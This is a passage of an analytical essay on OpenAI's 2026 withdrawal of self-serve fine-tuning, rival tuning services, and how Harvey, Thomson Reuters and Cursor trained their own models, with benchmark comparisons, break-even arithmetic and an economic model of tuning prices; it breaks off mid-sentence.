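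A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use the resulting model for eight days. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although it promises on its deprecation page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna, a cheap general-purpose model, as the replacement, and says that customers who want to keep an old model may in some cases be able to rent dedicated capacity through its sales team.

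OpenAI never opened GPT-5 or any later model to public fine-tuning. It came closest in October 2025, when *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced a private trial of RL on GPT-5 with "dozens of customers", intended to lead to a wider release. Customers in the trial could train the model to use their own tools and write their own graders. Seven months later, OpenAI said it would add no new models to its fine-tuning platform while winding it down. The fine-tuning section of its November 2026 price list contains only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

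### Had prompting made tuning unnecessary?

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, it said, it was seeing fewer uses that required tuning.

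The part about instructions and formats is plausible, since those were the main benefits OpenAI had advertised for tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prices also support the claim about cost. Tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, while GPT-6.2 Sol, a much newer general-purpose model, costs $2 and $10. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.05 and $0.25 at a reduced rate for slower processing. If its standard rate is twice that, as it is for the other models listed at both rates, tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs eight times as much for input and more than six times as much for output.

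But OpenAI set all these prices and decided which models customers could tune. A tuned GPT-6 Luna might have been cheap and accurate, but nobody outside the company could try it. Demand for tuning a 2025 model was bound to fall as better general-purpose models came out, even if customers would have paid to tune the newer models too. The email is good evidence that tuned GPT-4.1 had become a poor buy for many purposes, but it can't show that tuning a newer model would have been one too.

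Some customers disagreed with OpenAI at once. In the developer thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, someone who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieval were not enough to keep a personality consistent. This is one anecdote, but personality is a plausible case for tuning because it is hard to write as rules. Tuned models also still had a large lead in relation extraction, though the general-purpose models in that comparison had no examples in their prompts.

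OpenAI then began withdrawing some of its prompting tools too. In October 2025 it had launched software that rewrote prompts automatically, using graders' scores and comments from people. The software was part of its Evals product, which OpenAI began winding down on 3 June 2026, less than four weeks after the tuning notice. At the same time, it is also withdrawing Agent Builder, a tool for designing automated workflows, and a feature for storing reusable prompts. The end of tuning therefore looks more like part of a wider reduction in developer tools than a technical judgment on tuning alone.

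Outside commentators mostly supported OpenAI, though they had interests of their own. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, argued that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, a company that sells evaluation and prompt-management tools for coding agents, and concluded that the software around the model is now the main engineering problem. He also suggested that OpenAI did what Jeremy Howard, one of ULMFiT's inventors, had recommended in 2023. But Howard had wanted continued pre-training in place of fine-tuning, and OpenAI's self-serve platform did not offer that.

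### Demand, computing power and safety

OpenAI published usage figures while fine-tuning was growing. By April 2024, eight months after it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. That is a respectable number of users for a specialised product, but a small part of OpenAI's business. In May 2026, OpenAI said more than a million businesses used its products. Even 10,000 fine-tuning customers would be less than 1% of them, although many of those businesses only use ChatGPT and have no reason to fine-tune a model.

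Training fees were probably small too. If customers had trained 300,000 models by April 2024 at $24 each, ten times the price in OpenAI's example, the fees would have totaled $7.2 million, less than a single contract at the minimum reported in 2025. OpenAI also earned money when customers used their tuned models, but it has never published how much.

Companies may have been slow to tune for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. Sacra's *Organizational Readiness Slowed Fine Tuning Adoption*, based on an interview with Kyle Corbitt, head of the tuning company OpenPipe, reports that a single engineering team at a start-up could record the company's requests, train a small model on them and switch to it. Large companies first had to pass security review, comply with data policies and approve a new supplier, and then decide who was responsible for the model. Corbitt has an obvious interest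 in blaming paperwork for weak sales, but his account fits OpenAI's own finding that large clients needed engineers on site.

Several developers guessed that OpenAI needed the computing power. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one expected tuning to return once the company had built more data centres. Tuned models are awkward to serve because each customer's version gets only part of the traffic, and the provider has to keep an old model online for as long as customers depend on tuned versions of it. LoRA greatly reduces the first problem but not the second. OpenAI was already retiring old models. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an April 2026 email that announced a round of shutdowns to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". The cost of keeping old models online is therefore a likely factor. The higher price of tuned models is weak evidence that they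 cost more to serve, because it could simply reflect what customers would pay.

Safety might also explain why OpenAI never opened its newer models to tuning. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. OpenAI had screened training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a GPT-4 system and later ran automatic safety tests on tuned versions of GPT-4o. It now sells GPT-6 Cyber, a model for computer security, only through a programme called Trusted Access. But the passages Sawers quotes from the email give no safety reason, and OpenAI would also have had reason to run a private trial with dozens of known customers if it was short of chips or wanted large contracts.

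### Engineers in place of a tuning service

On 11 May 2026, four days after the tuning notice, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned business that sends engineers into large organisations to connect its models to their data, tools and procedures. The company started with more than $4 billion from OpenAI and 19 investment and consulting firms, and with about 150 staff from Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI had agreed to buy. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, which brought its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

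The announcement doesn't mention tuning, and a plan of this size must have been in preparation for months, so the dates alone don't show that one decision caused the other. The new company does show where OpenAI expected to make money from adapting its models. An engineer who writes prompts and connects databases can move the client to the next OpenAI model when it comes out, but a client using a tuned GPT-4.1 would have to repeat the tuning on the new model. OpenAI makes easy upgrades a selling point in the announcement, promising systems "designed to improve as new models, tools, and deployment patterns come online".

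OpenAI also still sells versions of its models for particular professions, but it now chooses the specialities itself and sells each version to many customers. In September, Riley (2026) reported on the version for lawyers in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. The GPT-6.2 version of Astra for Law costs the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Rosalind, for the life sciences, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much.

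Harvey's relationship with OpenAI changed in the same way. Harvey once commissioned its own model, but in OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it praises a general-purpose one for better formatting and for using more background material. Even so, Harvey has since trained a model of its own called Tenet.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI dropped self-serve fine-tuning mainly because its staff and chips were more useful elsewhere. Better prompting made the decision easier by giving most customers an alternative. Only OpenAI's internal figures could show how much each reason mattered.

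### The companies that still sell tuning

Microsoft was giving its customers nearly the opposite advice at the time, partly about the same models. In a February 2026 guide, Microsoft argued that prompts and retrieval don't change how a model behaves and that tuning will solve that problem. It offers supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and RL on both OpenAI's models and open ones. On 16 April, three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) made RL on o4-mini available from more than 13 of its cloud regions at lower prices. Both companies earn money from OpenAI's models, so the models' capabilities don't easily explain the disagreement. Microsoft also rents out the computing power that tuning jobs use.

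Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, built its business around tuning. It launched its service, Tinker, in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* records. OpenAI's customers uploaded a file and waited for a model. Tinker's customers write the training program themselves and control it through four commands:

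1. `sample` makes the model write an answer.
2. `forward_backward` calculates how the weights should change, given the customer's data and scoring.
3. `optim_step` makes the change.
4. `save_state` stores the result.

The company behind Tinker runs the chips and deals with breakdowns. Customers get nearly as much freedom as a developer doing its own post-training, but they need to know how to do it. Tinker's first users were researchers who already had that experience and wanted to avoid managing hardware. The service started with 14 Qwen and Llama models and has since added more than 20, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, with sizes from 4 billion to a trillion weights.

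In its report on Tinker's first year, Thinking Machines Lab argues that few companies tuned models because no service was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. The company says business customers have since trained models that beat the leading general-purpose ones at their tasks, including financial judgment, hardware design and search. Customers chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often tuning projects fail. But they do suggest that tuning can still improve results at some tasks, even as general-purpose models get better.

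The company also began making models for its customers to tune. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, released in July. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that the model was not the best available and presented it as a starting point for firms' own versions.

A successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) reports that in an investment analysis task, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 RL steps to reach the level that the previous small model reached after 200. In another demonstration, it tuned a small Qwen model itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes, at a cost of $426. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes. The tuned model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower, though this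 doesn't measure how much better it was at any useful task.

If a tuned model saves 4 cents a request, a $426 project pays for itself after 10,650 requests. The $426 doesn't include the work of collecting good examples, which an automated tuner can't do when employees haven't written down what they know.

Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, sells two kinds of tuning. Customers can leave the process to the company or write their own training program for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, using the newer service advertised in *Together Post-Training*. The company promises customers that they will own their tuned models, which OpenAI's customers could not. CostBench, a price-comparison site, put Together's tuning at $0.48 to $8 per million tokens in June 2026. At those prices, three passes through 5 million tokens of examples would cost $7.20 to $120, compared with $375 for GPT-4.1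 at OpenAI. For a company of any size, all these amounts are trivial compared with the salaries of the people who prepare the data.

Among the three leading American developers, only OpenAI had decided to stop offering fine-tuning by May 2026. According to Sawers, businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. Amazon had also introduced Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of its own Nova models, in December 2025.

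Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, thinks most engineers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing its weights, while a few companies with specialist teams and their own clusters of chips train models more than ever. He names Cursor and Cognition, which both sell programming tools, as examples of such companies.

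## Why are application companies training their own models?

Cursor makes a code editor, while Harvey and Thomson Reuters sell software to lawyers. All three have relied on other companies' models, and in 2026 each released its own large model, made by tuning a Chinese open-weight model. Renting models had become expensive, and some of the companies they rented from had become competitors. Tuning made each model better at its owner's work, but most of the savings seem to come from switching to open weights, which doesn't require tuning.

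### Harvey's bills and its suppliers

Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI product include model fees, so a company at minus 50% spends $1.50 for every dollar its customers pay. Customers had started using Harvey's agents much more after an update in March, and the company's token use rose twentyfold during the year.

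Harvey's margin turned positive again after the company released its own model, Tenet, in August and made other changes to how it uses AI. Bloomberg's figures come from unnamed sources, and Harvey declined to comment on them, so it's unclear how much Tenet contributed to the recovery.

Training a model is a fixed cost, but Harvey still has to pay for computing power every time its model writes a token. *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, an article in The Next Web, is therefore only partly right that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one.

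Harvey also had reason to worry about its suppliers. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey and sells it models, but since September it has also sold a version of its own model for lawyers. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned in July that closed models give their providers "immense leverage". His example was Anthropic, which cut off the coding tool Windsurf while building its own coding product. Mistral offers open-weight models, so Mensch benefits from this worry. In September, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI moved to end its contract with the company, citing earlier breaches of its terms by Musk's businesses. The dispute shows why a company might want a substitute ready, though it can't have been Cursor's reason for building Composer 2, which was released six months earlier.

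An open-weight model doesn't entirely remove a company's dependence on model developers. Harvey's annualised revenue is more than $350 million, far above the $20 million at which Kimi K3's licence can require a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. Harvey also depends on someone releasing a better open model next year. But Moonshot can't retire or change the price of a copy that Harvey runs on rented chips, whereas OpenAI can do both with GPT-4.1.

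### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey couldn't train on its customers' documents, because they are confidential and often legally privileged. Public sources contain finished contracts but rarely the emails, drafts and supporting files that lawyers worked from. In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra explains how its lawyers invented the missing material:

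1. A lawyer decides which problems a set of files should contain, such as a missing contract or two that contradict each other, and writes the grading criteria.
2. The lawyer uses a coding model to generate files that contain those problems.
3. Outside firms that employ experts, including Mercor and Snorkel, make the documents more realistic.
4. The model in training reviews the files, and a grader checks whether it found the problems.

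This makes grading much easier, since the lawyer knows the answers before the files exist.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training itself. The company used about 1,750 tasks, each with an instruction of around 50 words, written like a request from a partner in a law firm, and an average of 50 criteria. The model searched the files, wrote its documents and saved them. An older Kimi model then graded the work, giving a reward that can be written as

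$$R = a f + b n + c\,\mathbf{1}[f = 1],$$

where $f$ is the share of criteria met, $n$ is the number of underlying legal issues solved, and the last term is a bonus for meeting every criterion. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each part counts. A small additional term favoured concise documents.

Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA add-on to Kimi K3 for two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. It used a method related to GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, with eight attempts at each task. Each pass through training involved only about 10,000 attempts, but the job needed so many chips because a single attempt could run to more than 1,000 turns.

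### One missed criterion fails the task

Harvey measures its models on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which it wrote and released. LAB has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. A model completes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Fireworks, which trained Tenet with Harvey, defends this rule by saying that one omission can undermine a whole document.

The rule makes small improvements look large. If a task has 50 criteria and the model meets each one independently with probability $p$, then it completes the task with probability

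$$P(\text{complete}) = p^{50}.$$

*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a LAB leaderboard run by the outside testing company Vals AI, reports that Kimi K3 meets 93.5% of criteria and Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3%. With these values as $p$, the predicted completion rates are 3.5% and 15%. The real rates are higher, at 12.9% and 27.1%, because failures cluster in the harder tasks. Still, Gemini 4 Argon completes about twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, although their scores on criteria differ by less than three percentage points.

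The stricter measure, which counts a task as complete only if the model meets every criterion, is often right for lawyers, since a merger memo that misses one serious risk may be dangerous to rely on. But some criteria concern formatting, and failing one of those lowers the score as much as missing the risk. Harvey also had to remove 17 criteria that no model could have met, which had made the tasks containing them impossible to complete.

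Fireworks gives these scores for Tenet and the model it started from:

| Test | Written by | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LAB, tasks completed | Harvey | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks completed | Harvey | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench (negotiating contracts) | Crosby | 49.3% | 55.5% |

LAB's private test set has 120 tasks, so Tenet completed about 24 of them and Kimi K3 about 13. That is a substantial gain, though Harvey did its own test of Tenet and took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. Harvey had also added a tool that lets the model declare its work finished. When Vals AI later added the same tool, along with other fixes, Kimi K3's score rose to 12.9%. The gain on LAB Contracts is one task out of 50.

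The last two tests matter more because Harvey didn't write them and says it didn't train Tenet on them. But for APEX Agents, Harvey used its own harness, and it reports that untuned Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in that harness. So 8.7 points of the 15.2-point gain come from the harness and 6.5 from the training. Mercor also supplied training data for Tenet, so it isn't fully independent. Redline Bench gives the clearest evidence of transfer, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness and Tenet still gained 6.2 points.

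Tenet seems to have become better at working through files rather than more knowledgeable about law. On the hard questions in PRBench, Scale AI's test of professional reasoning, Tenet's score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which could be due to chance.

### Have general models overtaken Tenet?

Tenet was second on LAB at its release. By 30 October, the top of Vals AI's board looked like this:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
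|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.0% | $13.63 |
| Wonder | 23.8% | $7.08 |
| Kimi K3, untuned | 12.9% | $4.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | $21.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | $25.46 |

Tenet isn't on this board, and Vals AI warns that scores from the older version aren't comparable. Kimi K3's scores on both versions allow a rough conversion. Tenet would score 21.8% on the new version if it kept its 8.9-point lead over Kimi K3, or 23.6% if it still completed 1.8 times as many tasks as Kimi K3. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark Open are ahead on either estimate, though each score is uncertain by about four points because the test has 120 tasks. General models have therefore probably caught up with Tenet within three months, at roughly twice the cost per task.

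Muse Spark Open is a particular problem for the argument that law needs a specialised model, because Meta released it as a general-purpose one. But its weights are open, so Harvey could build the next Tenet on it.

### Thomson and the problem of forgetting

Thomson Reuters owns one of the largest collections of legal text in the world and wanted a model to learn from it. It first tried simple LoRA tuning, according to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. The tuned models improved at the target tasks and got worse at others. The company then built a much longer process, which Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe in detail. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights, and changed all of them in these stages:

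1. They changed how Qwen answered contested political and historical questions, using principles from a public project.
2. They continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. A third came from the company's own documents, a third from rewritten versions of them, and a third from general text.
3. They averaged the resulting weights with those from before stage 2.
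4. They used direct preference optimisation, first on a broad mixture and then on long research tasks.
5. They used RL on tasks such as searching legal databases and writing reports with accurate citations.

Qwen3.5 was already a finished model, and more next-word training wears away the skills that its developer's post-training had added. The averaging in stage 3 repairs most of this damage. If $W_0$ stands for the weights before stage 2 and $W_1$ for those after it, the merged model has the weights

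$$W = (1 - \alpha) W_0 + \alpha W_1,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the new training to keep. One might expect gentle training to be the safest way of preserving old skills, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs all reduced forgetting, but they weakened the legal learning about as much. After post-training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped stage 2 altogether. Strong training followed by a small $\alpha$ did better on both legal and general tests.

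Thomson averaged 78.5 on the company's 24 tests, up from 73.0 for Qwen3.5 and just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5. Just over half of this gain comes from two tests, political neutrality (51.5 to 97.3) and work with long documents (53.0 to 75.3). The long-document score reached 74.6 after the first stage, which was unrelated to long documents, so Qwen's low starting score may partly reflect a problem with the test set-up.

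On the ten legal tests, the average rose by a more modest 5.1 points:

| | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model, came out in June, two months before the Thomson report. Thomson Reuters could have switched to it and got nearly the same legal and tax averages, with much better coding performance, without training its own model. The training still has value because the company could now apply its method to GLM-5.2.

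The team also trained a version with 35 billion weights, which averaged 75.2 on the legal tests. It outscored the untuned Qwen3.5 model with eleven times as many weights, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run on millions of documents.

In a separate blind study, experts compared more than 3,000 conversations and preferred Thomson's answers to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the others searched the web. It led clearly on legal questions, but results on general questions were mixed. The study is good evidence for Thomson Reuters's product, but a general model with the same databases might have done as well.

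### Composer 2 and training inside the product

Cursor's customers let an agent work in their own code, so the company can reproduce the setting where people will use its model far more exactly than a supplier to law firms can. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, partly by testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code.

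The team first continued the model's pre-training on a mixture of mostly code. To check that this was worth the expense, it trained copies of a smaller Qwen model for three different lengths of time, then gave each the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards in RL. The gains from continued pre-training and RL therefore seem to add up, at least for code.

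For the RL stage, Cursor gave the model the same tools that its customers' agents use, in copies of real coding environments. The reward covered more than correct code. It also included penalties for habits that annoy programmers, such as starting a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. Going from one unit of effort to two then adds 0.17 to the penalty, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. The model therefore learns to answer simple requests quickly without stopping early on hard ones.

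Cursor also tested whether RL had only made Composer more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, as Yue and colleagues had found in their experiments. Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training, which suggests it learned to solve some new problems. However, Cursor used far more varied tasks than the earlier experiments.

The table gives each model's score in Cursor's harness, with its developer's published score in brackets. For Opus on Terminal-Bench, both scores come from other harnesses.

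| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 | 75.8 (77.8) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) | 58.0 (65.4) |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. Cursor has good reasons to prefer this test to public ones. The typical task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and the request is short and vague, as real requests often are. But a model trained in Cursor's harness on similar work has an advantage on this test over a model that has never used the harness.

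On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points when both used Cursor's harness, but it beat the score that Moonshot AI reports for Kimi by only 0.7 points. Much of what Composer learned for this kind of task may therefore be how to use Cursor's tools. That still benefits Cursor's customers, who use those tools every day.

### How many tokens pay for a model?

If training costs $F$ and the new model saves $s$ dollars per million tokens, the company breaks even after

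$$N = \frac{F}{s}$$

million tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate that Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole effort, including staff, experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million. An assumed saving of $5 per million tokens equals the gap between the input prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8, and Kimi K3, at $3. At that rate, the final run pays for itself after 90 billion tokens and the whole effort after 8 trillion.

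Agents usually save less than list prices suggest. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-6 Astra cost $25.46 for 11.0 million tokens, or $2.31 per million, and Kimi K3 cost $4.14 for 7.5 million, or $0.55 per million. Both figures are far below the list prices, presumably because agents reread the same files at every turn and providers charge less for text they have already processed. The saving is then $1.76 per million tokens:

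| Cost to recover | Tokens needed, saving $5 per million | Tokens needed, saving $1.76 per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| $450,000 (final run) | 90 billion | 256 billion |
| $40 million (whole effort) | 8 trillion | 23 trillion |

Tasks as long as those in LAB use 7.5 million tokens each, so 8 trillion tokens would cover about a million of them. A large company might run that many, but a small law firm never would.

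For a company that has none of the necessary staff, data or tests, the relevant cost is the $40 million. Thomson Reuters has already spent that money, mostly on research and software it can reuse, so its next model has to earn back only the cost of the new training run and the salaries of the people who work on it. The $40 million also excludes what the company already had, which according to Lorica was more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, several trillion tokens of text and decades of careful labelling.

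Whether training saves money also depends on which model the company would otherwise have bought. GPT-6.2 Sol costs less per token than most hosts charge for Kimi K3, so a company that would be satisfied with Sol saves nothing by training its own model of Kimi K3's size, however many tokens it uses.

More importantly, the formula counts savings from open weights as savings from tuning. Harvey could have run Kimi K3 without tuning it for slightly less money per task. Fireworks reports a cost of $5.62 per LAB task for Kimi K3 and $5.92 for Tenet. But tuning increased the share of tasks completed. Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives about $52 per completed task for Kimi K3 and $30 for Tenet, a saving of $22. Training used about 220,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, training cost $1.1 million, which Harvey would recover after about 50,000 completed tasks. Paying the lawyers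 who wrote the training data and checking the four in five tasks that Tenet still gets wrong would add to the cost.

### The work that companies still send elsewhere

None of the three companies has replaced its suppliers. Thomson Reuters uses its own model, Thomson, for 5 to 10% of the model use in its AI assistant, CoCounsel, mainly to read large collections of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. The rest goes to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones. These details come from Lorica's interview with Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, published by The Data Exchange as *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). Cursor also offers Composer next to other companies' models. Decagon, which sells customer service agents, has gone much further and sends 80% of queries to its own models.

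This division makes economic sense. Reading 10,000 contracts uses many tokens, and the company knows how to check the results, so it can easily measure both the savings and the quality. An unusual legal question uses few tokens, and a mistake could cost far more than the model.

Anthropic makes the same point, which serves its own interest. At an investor forum, it showed a slide about start-ups that build their own models and pointed out that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. In September, a month after Tenet came out, OpenAI published its own account of how Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra to analyse court information and draft documents.

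These claims are hard to reconcile with LAB, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 complete fewer tasks than untuned Kimi K3. Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how much Harvey needs them, or perhaps LAB misses much of what lawyers value in a draft. Pereyra gives some support to the second explanation. He says that customers' preferences differ and that Harvey's benchmarks don't catch everything. A model can do very well on them because it has adapted to that kind of task, he says, and then "falls apart" as a general assistant. Harvey can't look at its customers' work, so it can't easily match its training tasks to that work, and a model that has learned to review a merger may be no better at drafting an email.

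It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. In one of Harvey's experiments, models had to find risks in collections of up to 80 million tokens. No ordinary system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% in a new harness that let it delegate reading to other agents, and 60.1% after tuning. Tuning accounted for most of the improvement, mainly by teaching the model to delegate more. But in a Stanford student project, *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, Nguyen and Reilly had more success on LAB with the harness than with RL, using a small Qwen model.

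### What changed after Harvey's first model?

Harvey has tried a custom model before, commissioning one for legal work from OpenAI in 2024. According to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, general reasoning models were beating the tuned model on Harvey's own test by mid-2025. Pereyra now says that tuning wasn't worth it in those years because the next pre-trained model quickly "absorbed" whatever tuning had added.

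He thinks strong open-weight models have changed this, along with training services that spare a company from building its own infrastructure. Harvey also created training data by inventing case files. The supply of models has kept growing since. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that without the October releases from Meta and the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would still outrank the best Western one. Customers who don't want Chinese software near confidential documents now have a serious alternative.

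However, newer general models still catch up with older tuned ones. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes an earlier experiment in which a tuned GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of LAB's criteria, more than any other model available, and completed 12.6% of the tasks. On Vals AI's October board, the untuned GLM-5.3 met 93.7% and completed 14.6%. These scores come from different versions of the test, so the exact gap means little, but the later general model had at least roughly caught up.

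Harvey is now better able to repeat the process. OpenAI kept the weights and training method of Harvey's first model, so Harvey couldn't simply apply the same training to a competitor's better model. It now owns its tasks and grading criteria and can use them to train any open model. Cursor's results show how this can work. Its first Composer scored 38.0 on CursorBench, but Kimi K2.5 later scored 36.0 without any training by Cursor, so the first model had lost most of its value. Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further and raised the score to 61.3.

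A company gains most from retraining its own model if the next general model is unlikely to learn the same material. C3 AI, which sells business software, has a programming system that doesn't appear in public text. According to Lorica, general models passed 11% of the company's coding tests with retrieval alone and around 60% with agents and tools, but the second setup took about two minutes to respond. C3 AI has now trained five generations of its own model, each time starting from a stronger open model.

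## Do commercial incentives decide which techniques AI companies promote?

Commercial interest explains much about which techniques AI companies sell, but it is a poor guide to whether those techniques work. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI gave customers opposite advice about tuning, partly about the same models, and the difference fits how each company earns money. Yet other companies have dropped techniques that suited their business, or adopted them only when better models made them practical. Economic theory helps separate commercial interest from technical merit, because it shows when a seller would withhold tuning even if it worked.

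### Why a seller might hold tuning back

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, describe a single company that sells a language model to buyers with different needs. A buyer can pay for input tokens $x$, output tokens $y$ and tuning tokens $z$, and gets results of quality

$$x^{\alpha}\, y^{\beta}\, (b+z)^{\gamma},$$

where $b$ is the quality of the untuned model and the exponents set how much each ingredient matters. More of any ingredient helps, but by less and less. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 sums up how much a buyer gains from quality across all its tasks. Buyers know their own $\theta$, while the seller knows only how common each value is, so it offers a menu of packages and lets buyers choose.

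A buyer with a high $\theta$ can pick a package meant for someone with a lower one, so the better the cheap package is, the less the seller can charge for the expensive one. The seller therefore makes the cheap packages worse than it would if it knew each buyer's $\theta$, and it can do this by leaving out tuning.

In the economists' main example, all three exponents are 1/4, $b$ is 1 and every token costs 1/8 to process. Tuning is then worth its cost for any buyer with

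$$\theta > \frac{b^{1/4}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

But the seller also counts the revenue it would lose from buyers with higher values, so it treats each buyer as if $\theta$ were only $(3\theta - 1)/2$. This equals 1/2 when $\theta$ is 2/3, so the seller tunes only for buyers with $\theta$ above 2/3. The last column below follows from the example's assumptions about how buyers differ.

| Buyer's $\theta$ | Best for buyer and seller together | What the seller offers | Share of buyers |
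|---|---|---|---:|
| Below 1/3 | Untuned model | Nothing | 56% |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Untuned model | Untuned model | 19% |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Tuned model | Untuned model | 14% |
| Above 2/3 | Tuned model | Tuned model | 11% |

Fine-tuning would be worth its cost to a quarter of the buyers, but fewer than half of those get it. The seller can implement the menu by charging an upfront fee and a price per token. A buyer with $\theta = 0.5$ pays a fee of 0.08 and twice the cost of each token, while a buyer with $\theta = 1$ pays a fee of 0.71 and gets the tokens at cost. Large customers therefore often pay less per token on average even though they spend more, according to TSE Reflect's summary of this research, *How should AI be priced?* (2026).

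So a seller's reluctance to offer tuning is weak evidence that tuning doesn't work. But the same formula supports the technical explanation. If the general model's quality $b$ rose from 1 to 16, the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 1, and no buyer would gain from tuning. That conclusion depends on adding $b$ and $z$, which assumes that a better general model can replace what tuning provides. The assumption is reasonable for school maths but much less so for an insurer's internal rules.

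The example also has only one seller. A competitor could make money by offering tuning to the 14% of buyers who want it and can't get it, which is roughly what tuning services did. A revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), adds open-source competitors and finds that competition changes both how much computing buyers get and which buyers a seller serves.

### Who does the work, and who gets the revenue?

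Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study a general developer and a specialist who bring a product to market together. The game has three steps:

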